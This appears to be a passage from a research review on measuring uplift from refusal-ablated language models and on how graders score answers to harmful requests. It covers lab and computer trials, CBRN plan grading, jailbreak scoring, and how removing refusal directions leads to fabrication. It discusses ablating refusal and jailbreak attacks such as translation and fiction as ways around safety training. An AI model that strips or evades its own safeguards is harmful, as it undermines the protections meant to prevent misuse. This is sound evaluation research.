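Nikolić and colleagues' fine-tuning result is a closer comparison, since it changed the weights without changing the questions. But the fine-tuning trained the models on correct answers in the subject they had been refusing, which could have made up for any damage. Ablation's effect on harmless test scores is a better guide. Ordinary chat models often lose little on these tests, while reasoning models can lose much more.

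The formula would work for ablation. Researchers could train a model to refuse harmless chemistry, ablate the resulting refusal direction, and compare its answers with the original model's. The artificial refusal might be easier to remove than a real one, but they could check every answer.

### Refusal-ablated models on hazardous-knowledge tests

Published accuracy scores for refusal-ablated models on hazardous-knowledge tests are scarce, if any exist. Epifantsev and colleagues came closest with their WMDP experiment, but they didn't grade any written answers after ablation. They also computed the refusal direction from general harmful prompts, which may not match WMDP's subjects well.

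The 30 defensive security tasks described earlier do have before-and-after scores, but they tested legitimate work and not hazardous knowledge.

The usual WMDP test would probably reveal little about the capability that refusal masks, because models rarely refuse its questions. Of the four open-weight models compared in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused any, at 0.6% in biology and 1.7% in chemistry. It scored 86.3% in biology and 73.3% in chemistry. Even if ablation turned every refusal into a correct answer, those scores would rise only to 86.9% and 75.0%. An unchanged score could still show that the edit had done no damage.

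Removing refusal could change scores more on other tests. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. Outsiders can't ablate refusal in those models because their weights are not public. An informative study would need an open-weight model that refuses many such questions, and graders would need to compare its written answers from before and after the ablation with an answer key.

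Tests of willingness can't measure uplift. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point on the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark described earlier, uplift becomes observable only after guardrails have failed. Abliterated models lack those guardrails, so evaluators can start measuring uplift in them.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. Earlier laboratory studies, including a Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the non-profit Active Site.

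Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

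The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models may have helped with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis combining the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

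The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes the result as some assurance that there was no large effect. That conclusion is reasonable if "large" means the very large effects that some benchmark scores might have suggested, but not if it includes a doubling of the odds.

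According to a post by the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and the trial's results is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

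Wrong answers also mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The table covers the 77 participants who had access to models.

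| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Made the correct product | 12 | 41% |

The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. If all 56 had reached the bench with a workable plan, the success rate there would be 21%. Counting only the 29 who did, it is 41%. Much of the failure that looked like poor laboratory work therefore happened earlier, at a stage where a model should have been able to help.

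The models often gave bad advice at that stage. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. The researchers can't say how many of the participants who chose the wrong DNA would have failed at the lab work anyway.

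### Novices at a computer

On computer-based tasks, models helped far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked either only with models or only without them.

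Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to more than 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the 22.2% that experts scored without models.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. Some participants may have rejected correct advice or failed to ask the right questions. Participants also had trouble judging their own answers. Those who were completely confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

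Models did not help on a long virology task. Participants with models scored 53.4%, and those without scored 58.2%. Both groups had already received the key scientific paper, so there was less for models to add, which fits the definition of uplift as a gain over other resources. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

The trial was also small, participants knew whether they had access to a model, and some test questions were available online. It measured participants' answers to questions, not whether anyone could put those answers into practice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this trial with Active Site's and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

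### Plans that experts grade

In a third kind of trial, people write a plan and experts judge whether it would work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of an unreleased model at Amazon, with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. Some used a search engine, some used the model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The experts did not know which plans had involved the model.

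Gupta and colleagues credited the model with "material uplift" only if it improved a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The quality of the model's instruction did not predict this result. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An evaluator who graded only the model's answers would have found the two subjects about equally worrying. People may already have been able to find much of the chemical instruction with a search engine, or they may have been unable to turn good instruction into a better plan.

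Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain untested. After the trial, Amazon added safety training and content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers retested it.

### What the trials imply for a model without refusal

None of the three trials compared a model with a refusal-ablated version of itself, so none measured how much uplift comes from removing refusal. In the laboratory trial, Active Site arranged for the models to run without external safety classifiers, although the models could still refuse. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Refusal was probably a minor obstacle in both trials, so removing it would probably have changed the results little. These results are better read as rough estimates of how much uplift a model of that generation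 could provide if it did not refuse.

That reading applies only to tasks that models mostly helped with. The Amazon retest suggests that refusal can matter more when a request is openly dangerous. Extra safety training and moderation brought uplift below the threshold, presumably by making the model less likely to help rather than by erasing its knowledge. If so, removing the model's refusals could restore some of the uplift.

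Most refusal-ablated models start from open weights, which limits their abilities only slightly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones. An ablated model released today could therefore be considerably more capable than the mid-2025 models that failed to help novices in the laboratory.

The edit could also reduce uplift if it makes the model make up more information or correct users' mistakes less often, since novices would have trouble noticing the errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible wrong answer may hinder misuse more than a refusal does, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

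A trial to measure the effect of removing refusal would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with an ordinary model, and one with a refusal-ablated version of the same model. The difference in success rates between the last two groups would be the uplift from removing refusal. Researchers could do this safely by training the model to refuse harmless tasks and testing people on those, as Nikolić and colleagues did. If 6.6% of people succeeded with the ordinary model, as in Active Site's internet group, the trial would need roughly 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

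Even a clear result would not translate directly into risk, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

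## How graders score answers to harmful requests

Trials with people are too slow and costly to run on every model, so most studies use a grader to score only the model's written answer. Four kinds of grader are common, and they differ in how much they take into account.

| Grader | What it reads | What it returns | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | The reply, or only its opening | Refusal or no refusal | Misses indirect refusals and mistakes disclaimers for refusals |
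| Safety classifier | The request and the reply | A label, such as "harmful" | Often ignores whether the answer is relevant or useful |
| Language model with a rubric | The request, the reply and written scoring rules | Labels and ratings | Gives credit to empty or merely plausible answers |
| Expert | The request and the reply, in the light of their own knowledge | Ratings or comments | Can review few answers and cannot confirm untested ones |

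### Matching refusal phrases

Phrase matching records a refusal if a reply contains words such as "I cannot". Many studies count every other reply as a successful attack, although this method doesn't use the request and so can't detect whether the reply answers it.

This works best when models refuse in stock phrases, as many do. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

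Other models decline less directly. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 refusal phrases from HarmBench with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The human labelers identified 94 refusals. The list matched 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the models used indirect language. It also wrongly flagged about four other replies. The list therefore gave a non-refusal rate of 72%, compared with 53% from the human labels. GPT-4o graded the same replies with 94% accuracy.

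A detector that reads only the start of a reply can miss refusals that take the form of a change of subject. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), such a detector agreed with a language-model grader on just 52.2% of 410 replies because it missed these refusals.

Phrase matching can also make the opposite mistake on refusal-ablated models, counting compliant answers as refusals. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) put 972 harmful requests to 42 edited versions of ten open-weight models. Phrase matching counted 39.9% of the replies as refusals, while WildGuard, an open safety classifier from Ai2, counted 31.5%. Much of the difference came from long answers with warnings and disclaimers late in the text, which WildGuard classified as compliance.

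The two graders also disagreed in both directions. Phrase matching alone counted 7,503 replies as refusals, and WildGuard alone counted 4,059. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one reports a refusal. For the edited models, $p_o$ was 0.717 and $p_e$ was 0.537, so $\kappa$ was $0.180 / 0.463 = 0.39$. For the unedited models, $\kappa$ was 0.73. The drop shows that the graders agree less after ablation, but nobody labelled these replies by hand, so we can't tell which grader is right.

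Averages can hide this disagreement. Phrase matching on only the first 100 tokens gave an average refusal rate of 32.0%, almost the same as WildGuard's. But for individual models, the two rates differed by about seven percentage points on average.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is usually a language model trained on labelled examples. It reads the request and the reply, then labels the reply as a refusal, as harmful, or both.

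Classifiers agree closely with people on many ordinary replies. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), WildGuard and a human annotator agreed on 525 of 540 replies. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven graders on 2,250 replies to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. The best grader, GuardReasoner-8B, matched the human refusal labels 95.1% of the time, while two people matched each other 97.9% of the time.

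Refusal seems easier to recognise than harmful help. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three classifiers with a reference grader for each task. The classifiers agreed with the reference grader on 94% to 95% of refusal labels, but on only 85% to 91% of labels for compliance with harmful requests. The refusal and compliance tests used different replies, which could explain some of the gap.

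A grader that closely matches human labels on one set of replies may not do so on another. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but seldom labelled compliance as refusal. Such errors would make the audited models look more willing to comply than they were.

Classifiers can disagree much more when an intervention damages the text. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) describes a defence that badly disrupted one model's output. WildGuard labelled 98.3% of the replies harmful, while the HarmBench classifier counted 33.3% as successful attacks. An evaluator using the HarmBench figure alone might have concluded that the defence made the model safer. Steering can disrupt text in the same way.

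The problem also affects refusal-ablated models whose text is mostly coherent. Among the replies that WildGuard did not count as refusals in Young's four main model families, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% harmful. Across all 42 edited models, about two-thirds of the non-refusals reached the 512-token limit, so the classifiers were often judging incomplete answers.

### StrongREJECT

A language model can apply more detailed criteria if an evaluator gives it a rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a widely used one. The grader reads the request and the reply, decides whether the model refused, and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

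$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The formula first rescales each rating so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. Suppose a reply does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. The ratings become 0.75 and 0.5, so the score is 0.625. If the grader had called the reply a refusal, the score would have been zero whatever the ratings.

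To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies to 60 harmful requests. The replies came from four models, including one without safety training, and covered 17 kinds of jailbreak. The researchers took the median of the five ratings as the correct score. The table shows how far several graders' scores were from that median, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive bias means the grader overstated the jailbreak's success.

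| Grader | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| Language model asked only about refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a five-point harmfulness rubric | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Most earlier graders overstated success because they gave credit for willingness to answer, even when the answer was useless. This error also affected comparisons between jailbreaks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrongREJECT ranked jailbreaks much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.846. Phrase matching had a rank correlation of −0.394, so it tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people rated lower. The jailbreak tax helps explain this, since the jailbreaks that got the most answers often made those answers worse.

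The rubric's average error is small partly because many of the replies were easy to score. The published averages imply that people gave about three-quarters of the replies a score of zero, and the rubric recognised these well. On the rest, its average error was 0.196, or about a fifth of the scale. This higher figure is a better guide to the rubric's error on a refusal-ablated model, which produces few plain refusals.

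The rubric also tells the grader to "err on the side of giving higher scores", for example by choosing 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. One extra point on either rating adds 0.125 to the final score. This instruction did not inflate scores overall in the comparison with human ratings. The same averages imply that partly useful replies scored slightly lower under the rubric than they did with people.

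The instruction could matter more when the grader is unsure whether the facts are right. Neither rating measures accuracy, which was not among the ten features Souly and colleagues considered when they designed the rubric. A detailed, confident fabrication could therefore get full marks. The hired labellers rated how far each reply had been "jailbroken", so the rubric's agreement with them does not show that it distinguishes true answers from false ones.

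### Irrelevant and empty answers

A grader should be able to reject an answer to the wrong question, even without checking facts. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders can do this. It defines a harmful answer as one that is unsafe, relevant to the request, and useful for achieving the request's goal.

For each harmful request, they collected four answers that met all three criteria and eight that did not. Three of the eight were safe replies, such as refusals. Three were answers to unrelated harmful requests. One only repeated the request, and the last agreed to help, with an opening such as "Sure, here is", and then stopped.

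One widely used rubric, called GPT-4 Judge in Souly and colleagues' comparison, did very badly. GPT-4o uses it to rate, from 1 to 5, how far a reply violates a developer's usage policy. Yang and colleagues took the highest rating among the three irrelevant answers to each request, and these averaged 4.41. Repetitions of the request averaged 4.66, and the empty agreements always got 5. Some harmful answers that began with a refusal before complying averaged only 4.01.

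The StrongREJECT rubric, which includes an instruction to treat irrelevant and unspecific replies as refusals, did much better. On its scale from 0 to 1, the highest-rated irrelevant answers averaged 0.22, compared with 0.85 under the other rubric after rescaling. The repetitions averaged 0.015, compared with 0.92.

JailbreakBench's rubric explicitly says that an answer which agrees to help but gives no harmful content is safe. Even with this instruction, GPT-4o gave such answers an average score of 0.96 out of 1. The high scores may be due to the answers' openings, which sound willing to help, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

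Yang and colleagues also scored each grader by its rankings. To get full credit on a request, a grader had to rank every harmful answer above all the others. StrongREJECT scored highest among the existing rubrics, at 0.750 out of 1. ROUGE, a much older method that measures what share of the words in a reference answer also appear in the reply, scored 0.823.

Word overlap is good at exposing empty answers because few of their words match the reference answer. But it needs a harmful reference answer for every request, and a reply with one wrong quantity can share nearly all its words with a correct one. The researchers then trained a classifier on 300 examples, many of them labelled with the help of ROUGE, and it scored 0.896. The classifier can grade without a reference answer, but it was not trained to check quantities.

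### The same attack at 96% and 2.7%

The choice of grader can change which attack looks strongest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. It scored the results by phrase matching, with a trained classifier, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. A rubric score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack, so the reply in the worked example would have counted as one.

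| Result | Phrase matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| An attack based on translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| An attack based on fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

The translation attack ranked first under phrase matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The researchers reviewed 50 of one model's final replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrases and no help.

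The rubric was not always the strictest grader. It counted more than a third of the fiction attack's attempts as successes, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so they could not measure how often each grader was wrong.

Scoring the best of many replies makes grader errors more serious. In another experiment, the researchers put each unchanged request to Llama 2 7B 100 times. Phrase matching found a success for every request, compared with half of them under the rubric. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of useless replies, independently each time. The chance that it passes at least one of 100 useless replies is

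$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A grader that is 99% accurate on individual replies could therefore produce a high success rate for a model that never gave a useful answer. Evaluators who count the best of several attempts need to test the grader on the whole procedure, not only on single replies.

### Complying and giving actionable detail

Some newer rubrics score compliance separately from actionable detail, meaning content specific enough to act on. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied three graders to versions of Llama 3 8B that differed in their safety training. Each version answered 520 harmful requests.

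| Version | Unsafe, by Llama Guard 3 | Average StrongREJECT score | Actionable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% |
| Trained on another model's ordinary safe replies | 37.5% | 0.260 | 21.9% |
| Trained on explanations of the harm | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% |

Llama Guard classified almost all the uncensored model's answers as unsafe, but little more than a quarter contained actionable content. Training the model on fixed refusals halved the unsafe rate. However, the share of answers with actionable content fell by only four percentage points, and the average StrongREJECT score rose slightly. Most of the apparent safety gain therefore seems to have come from replacing answers that would have given little practical help.

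If removing refusal from a model raised its unsafe rate from 45% to 93%, actionable content might rise very little. Even the 27.5% could include wrong answers, because the rubric measures how specific an answer is.

Separate scores can also reveal replies that count as successes but provide no real help with the harmful request. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied how changing a single neuron affects refusal. An automated grader first counted a reply as a success if it was coherent and did not refuse. Changing the strongest neuron succeeded on 20 of 24 harmful prompts by this measure, but when Liu audited the content of the replies, none provided genuine harmful help.

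Liu therefore uses a stricter category that requires a reply to be coherent, on task, compliant and actionable. Of six neurons that affected refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, only three produced any replies that met this standard. The actionable content appeared only later in the replies, so a grader that read just the opening would have missed it. A short generation limit can hide capability for the same reason.

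### Human labellers and experts

Developers check automated graders against human labels, and those labels depend on what the labelers know. A general reader can usually tell whether a model declined, but only a specialist is likely to notice that a laboratory protocol omits a control or that a plausible-looking quantity is ten times too large.

Cost limits how many answers people can read. Souly and colleagues spent their $2,500 labelling budget on five ratings for each of 1,361 replies, about 37 cents per rating. Specialists would cost far more and might need hours for a long technical answer. Expert agreement, as in the Amazon trial, is also weaker evidence than a successful experiment.

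One compromise is to let automated graders handle most replies and send the difficult ones to an expert. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefusalBench* for 141 prompts about protein design, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins and dangerous pathogens. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models. Three language models from other developers classified every reply, and the researchers used the majority label, or the most restrictive one if all three disagreed.

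The three graders gave widely different labels to 257 of 12,684 replies in the main run. In all but one of these, they disagreed about the type of refusal, not about whether the model had refused. A specialist then reviewed a tenth of the 257, or about 26 replies. This review can clarify borderline categories, but it cannot catch a mistake that all three graders make. To find such mistakes, the specialist would also have to review a random sample of replies on which the graders agreed.

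### How to count a partial answer

A refusal rate can change substantially even when every grader agrees on what a reply contains. Some models answer part of a request, leave out important elements and add warnings. Weidener and colleagues sorted replies into five categories, which give three different refusal rates depending on which categories count as refusals.

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Strict rate | With non-responsive replies | Lenient rate |
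|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 52.8% | No | No | No |
| Partial answer with hedging | 15.8% | No | No | Yes |
| Indirect refusal | 1.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-responsive | 1.3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Refusal rate** | | **30.2%** | **31.5%** | **47.3%** |

Counting partial answers as refusals raises the refusal rate by 15.8 percentage points overall. The increase was 18.0 points for ordinary human proteins but 13.5 for the most sensitive targets, where models more often refused outright. Counting them this way therefore makes models look somewhat less able to distinguish risky requests from harmless ones.

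*RefusalBench* defines "strict" refusal in two ways. Its results count direct and indirect refusals, but its methods section defines the headline rate as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, which would give 30.4%. The difference is tiny here, but it could be large for a model that often deflects or returns unfinished text.

Other studies define refusal differently. *Which Words a Model Fears* counts a reply as a refusal if it states a refusal, even if it then provides the content. The grader in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counts a partial answer as not refused. A model that writes "I can't help with all of that" and then answers half the question could count as refusing in the first study and complying in the second.

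A partial answer, like a refusal, can reflect either unwillingness or ignorance. Weidener and colleagues therefore also record the reason stated in each reply, with separate labels for safety policy, lack of ability and missing information. The stated reason may not be the real one.

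## How graders score answers when the model lacks the information

When a model doesn't know an answer, it can abstain or fabricate one, and its choice depends only partly on what it knows. Vladimir Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 harmless factual questions. The model answered 30% correctly and 51% wrongly, and abstained on 19%. It abstained only on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On obscure older questions, whose answers were probably in the training data, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never abstained. The model seems to have reacted to the date in the question rather than to a gap in its knowledge.

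The model was only slightly more confident in its correct answers than in its other replies. It typically assigned each token a probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others, and its most confident fabrications reached 0.95. A grader that counted every reply except an abstention as a success would have given this model 81%.

### How steering against refusal affects abstention

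An edit that stops a model from refusing could also stop it from abstaining. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026). For each direction, they wrote 64 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in the phrase that should make the model decline. For missing knowledge, for example, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. They then added or subtracted each direction in Qwen3-4B and tested the model on 128 new pairs of each kind.

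Subtracting the direction for missing knowledge, harm or ambiguity at a suitable middle layer made the model decline less often for that reason. Steering along the missing-knowledge or harm direction also changed how often it declined for the other two reasons. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often it declined questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, but not how often it declined harmful requests.

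In one test, the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The unedited model didn't recall such a character and gave no name. After they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. The automated judge recorded only whether the model abstained, so the study gives no fabrication rate. But these questions were about invented people and works, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

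The missing-knowledge and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19, which is low but about ten times what two random directions would typically have in this model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap, with similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each on a single topic: a question about something that doesn't exist, a harmful request, and an answerable version of each.

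The two results aren't directly comparable because Son and colleagues reported the layer where the directions were most alike, while Itai and colleagues compared directions from different layers. Son and colleagues also took their unanswerable questions from sensitive topics, such as personal data and cybersecurity, so the models may have declined some of them partly for safety reasons. The size of the overlap matters for ablation because removing the harm direction would shorten a signal along the missing-knowledge direction by 2% at a similarity of 0.19, but by about a third at 0.75.

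The overlap was also uneven. Classifiers that Son and colleagues trained to separate harmful requests from their answerable versions were 80% to 86% accurate on the missing-knowledge questions. Classifiers trained on missing knowledge were only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. The harm direction may therefore contain more of what the two kinds of declining share, which would make it riskier to remove than the missing-knowledge direction.

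After Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B against abstention. Most abstentions became fabrications, while correct answers stayed correct. Steering toward abstention made most fabrications begin like abstentions, but only about a third of those replies went on to abstain. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations produced the same share. The steering direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins rather than what the model knows.

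### Does the model use an "unknown entity" feature?

Evaluators could use an internal signal for unfamiliar names, if a model had one, to tell ignorance from unwillingness. In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues published a candidate, a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that was more active for unknown entities than for known ones. Strengthening this feature made the model abstain far more often. In October 2026, Che and Li tested whether the model relies on the feature without steering (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026).

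The experiment used 400 questions about cities, films, songs and basketball players that the model did not know. Each question was asked three times, with the feature changed only at the last token of the name.

| Feature's activation | Replies that abstained |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| Set to 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| Set to 117.8, far above that range | 49.0% |

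Steering at the natural level changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Only the extreme level, 117.8, had a clear effect. Steering that strongly can trigger processes in later layers that ordinary variation in the feature never triggers. The result therefore shows that the feature can control abstention, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to abstain.

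Che and Li also swapped the feature's values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown one. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying it the other way removed 7%. Neither effect was statistically significant.

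This is evidence against a large role for the feature, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, and the edit covered only one token. For comparison, when Che and Li removed a refusal direction at one layer and token, refusals fell by 6 points, compared with 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token.

A broader representation of unfamiliarity, the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for known and unknown entities, had more effect. Copying the component along this direction from unknown to known entities reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. The signal was nearly enough to produce abstention, but the model still abstained without it, probably because it had other sources for the same information. Steering a model into saying "I don't know" doesn't show that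 the model had detected its own ignorance.

### Where graders go wrong

A grader that matches phrases can mistake an abstention such as "I cannot say" for a refusal, so it may still count many refusals after an evaluator has ablated refusal. The evaluator may conclude that the edit was too weak and strengthen it until the model stops abstaining. The model then makes up answers where it had honestly abstained, and the grader counts them as successes.

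Phrase matching also becomes less reliable when steering changes how a model writes. Che and Li repeated the original steering experiment, which applied strong steering to several tokens, and scored the replies with both a phrase rule and a language-model judge. Without steering, the measured abstention rates were almost the same, at 32.5% with the phrase rule and 33.0% with the judge. With steering, they were 92.3% and 79.0%. The judge counted even a heavily hedged reply as an answer if it contained a substantive one, which probably explains much of the difference. Relying on the phrase rule would have overstated the effect of steering by about 14 points.

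The StrongREJECT rubric fails differently, because it can give full marks to a convincing fabrication but gives none to an honest abstention. If ablation also removes words that express uncertainty, as it did in the investment study, the same fabrication may score higher.

A grader's agreement with human labels doesn't show that it can recognise fabrications if the labellers never checked the facts. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that matched human labels on 97% of 330 replies. The labellers had marked a reply as successful if it showed an understanding of the request and gave a complete, clear and on-topic answer. A fabricated answer could meet all of these criteria.

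A grader also needs to know the subject. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six automatic methods for detecting false answers on 600 replies that four models, each with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, gave to harmless questions. The best method had an AUROC of 0.688, meaning it rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three methods, including a language-model judge, tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than false ones. Stronger judges may do better, but specialised weapons questions are harder to check than the general questions in this test.

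### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions. It first refuses 90 of them, and after an edit it refuses none. It never abstains, and it is no more likely to refuse a question it knows than one it doesn't, so at first it answers ten questions and gets two right. A grader gives 0.9 to every fluent answer and zero to every refusal. Its average score rises from

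$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{100} = 0.09 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{100 \times 0.9}{100} = 0.90$$

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency-based score | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Correct written answers | 2 | 20 |
| Fabrications | 8 | 80 |
| Questions the model knows | 20 | 20 |
| Four-option accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| The same, corrected for guessing | 20% | 20% |

After the edit, the model gives 18 correct answers that it previously withheld. But the fluency-based score would have risen just as much for a model that couldn't answer any of the questions correctly. A model that could answer the same 20 questions correctly and abstained on the other 80 would score only 0.18, so the grader would rate the more honest model as far less capable.

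The multiple-choice figures assume that the model never refuses in that format. It gets the 20 questions it knows right, plus about a quarter of the other 80 by guessing, which makes 40. If $K$ is the share of questions it knows and $k$ is the number of options, its expected accuracy $a$ and the correction for guessing are

$$a = K + \frac{1-K}{k}, \qquad K = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here the correction gives $(0.40 - 0.25) \div 0.75 = 0.20$. Random guessing adds a standard error of about five percentage points on a test of this length.

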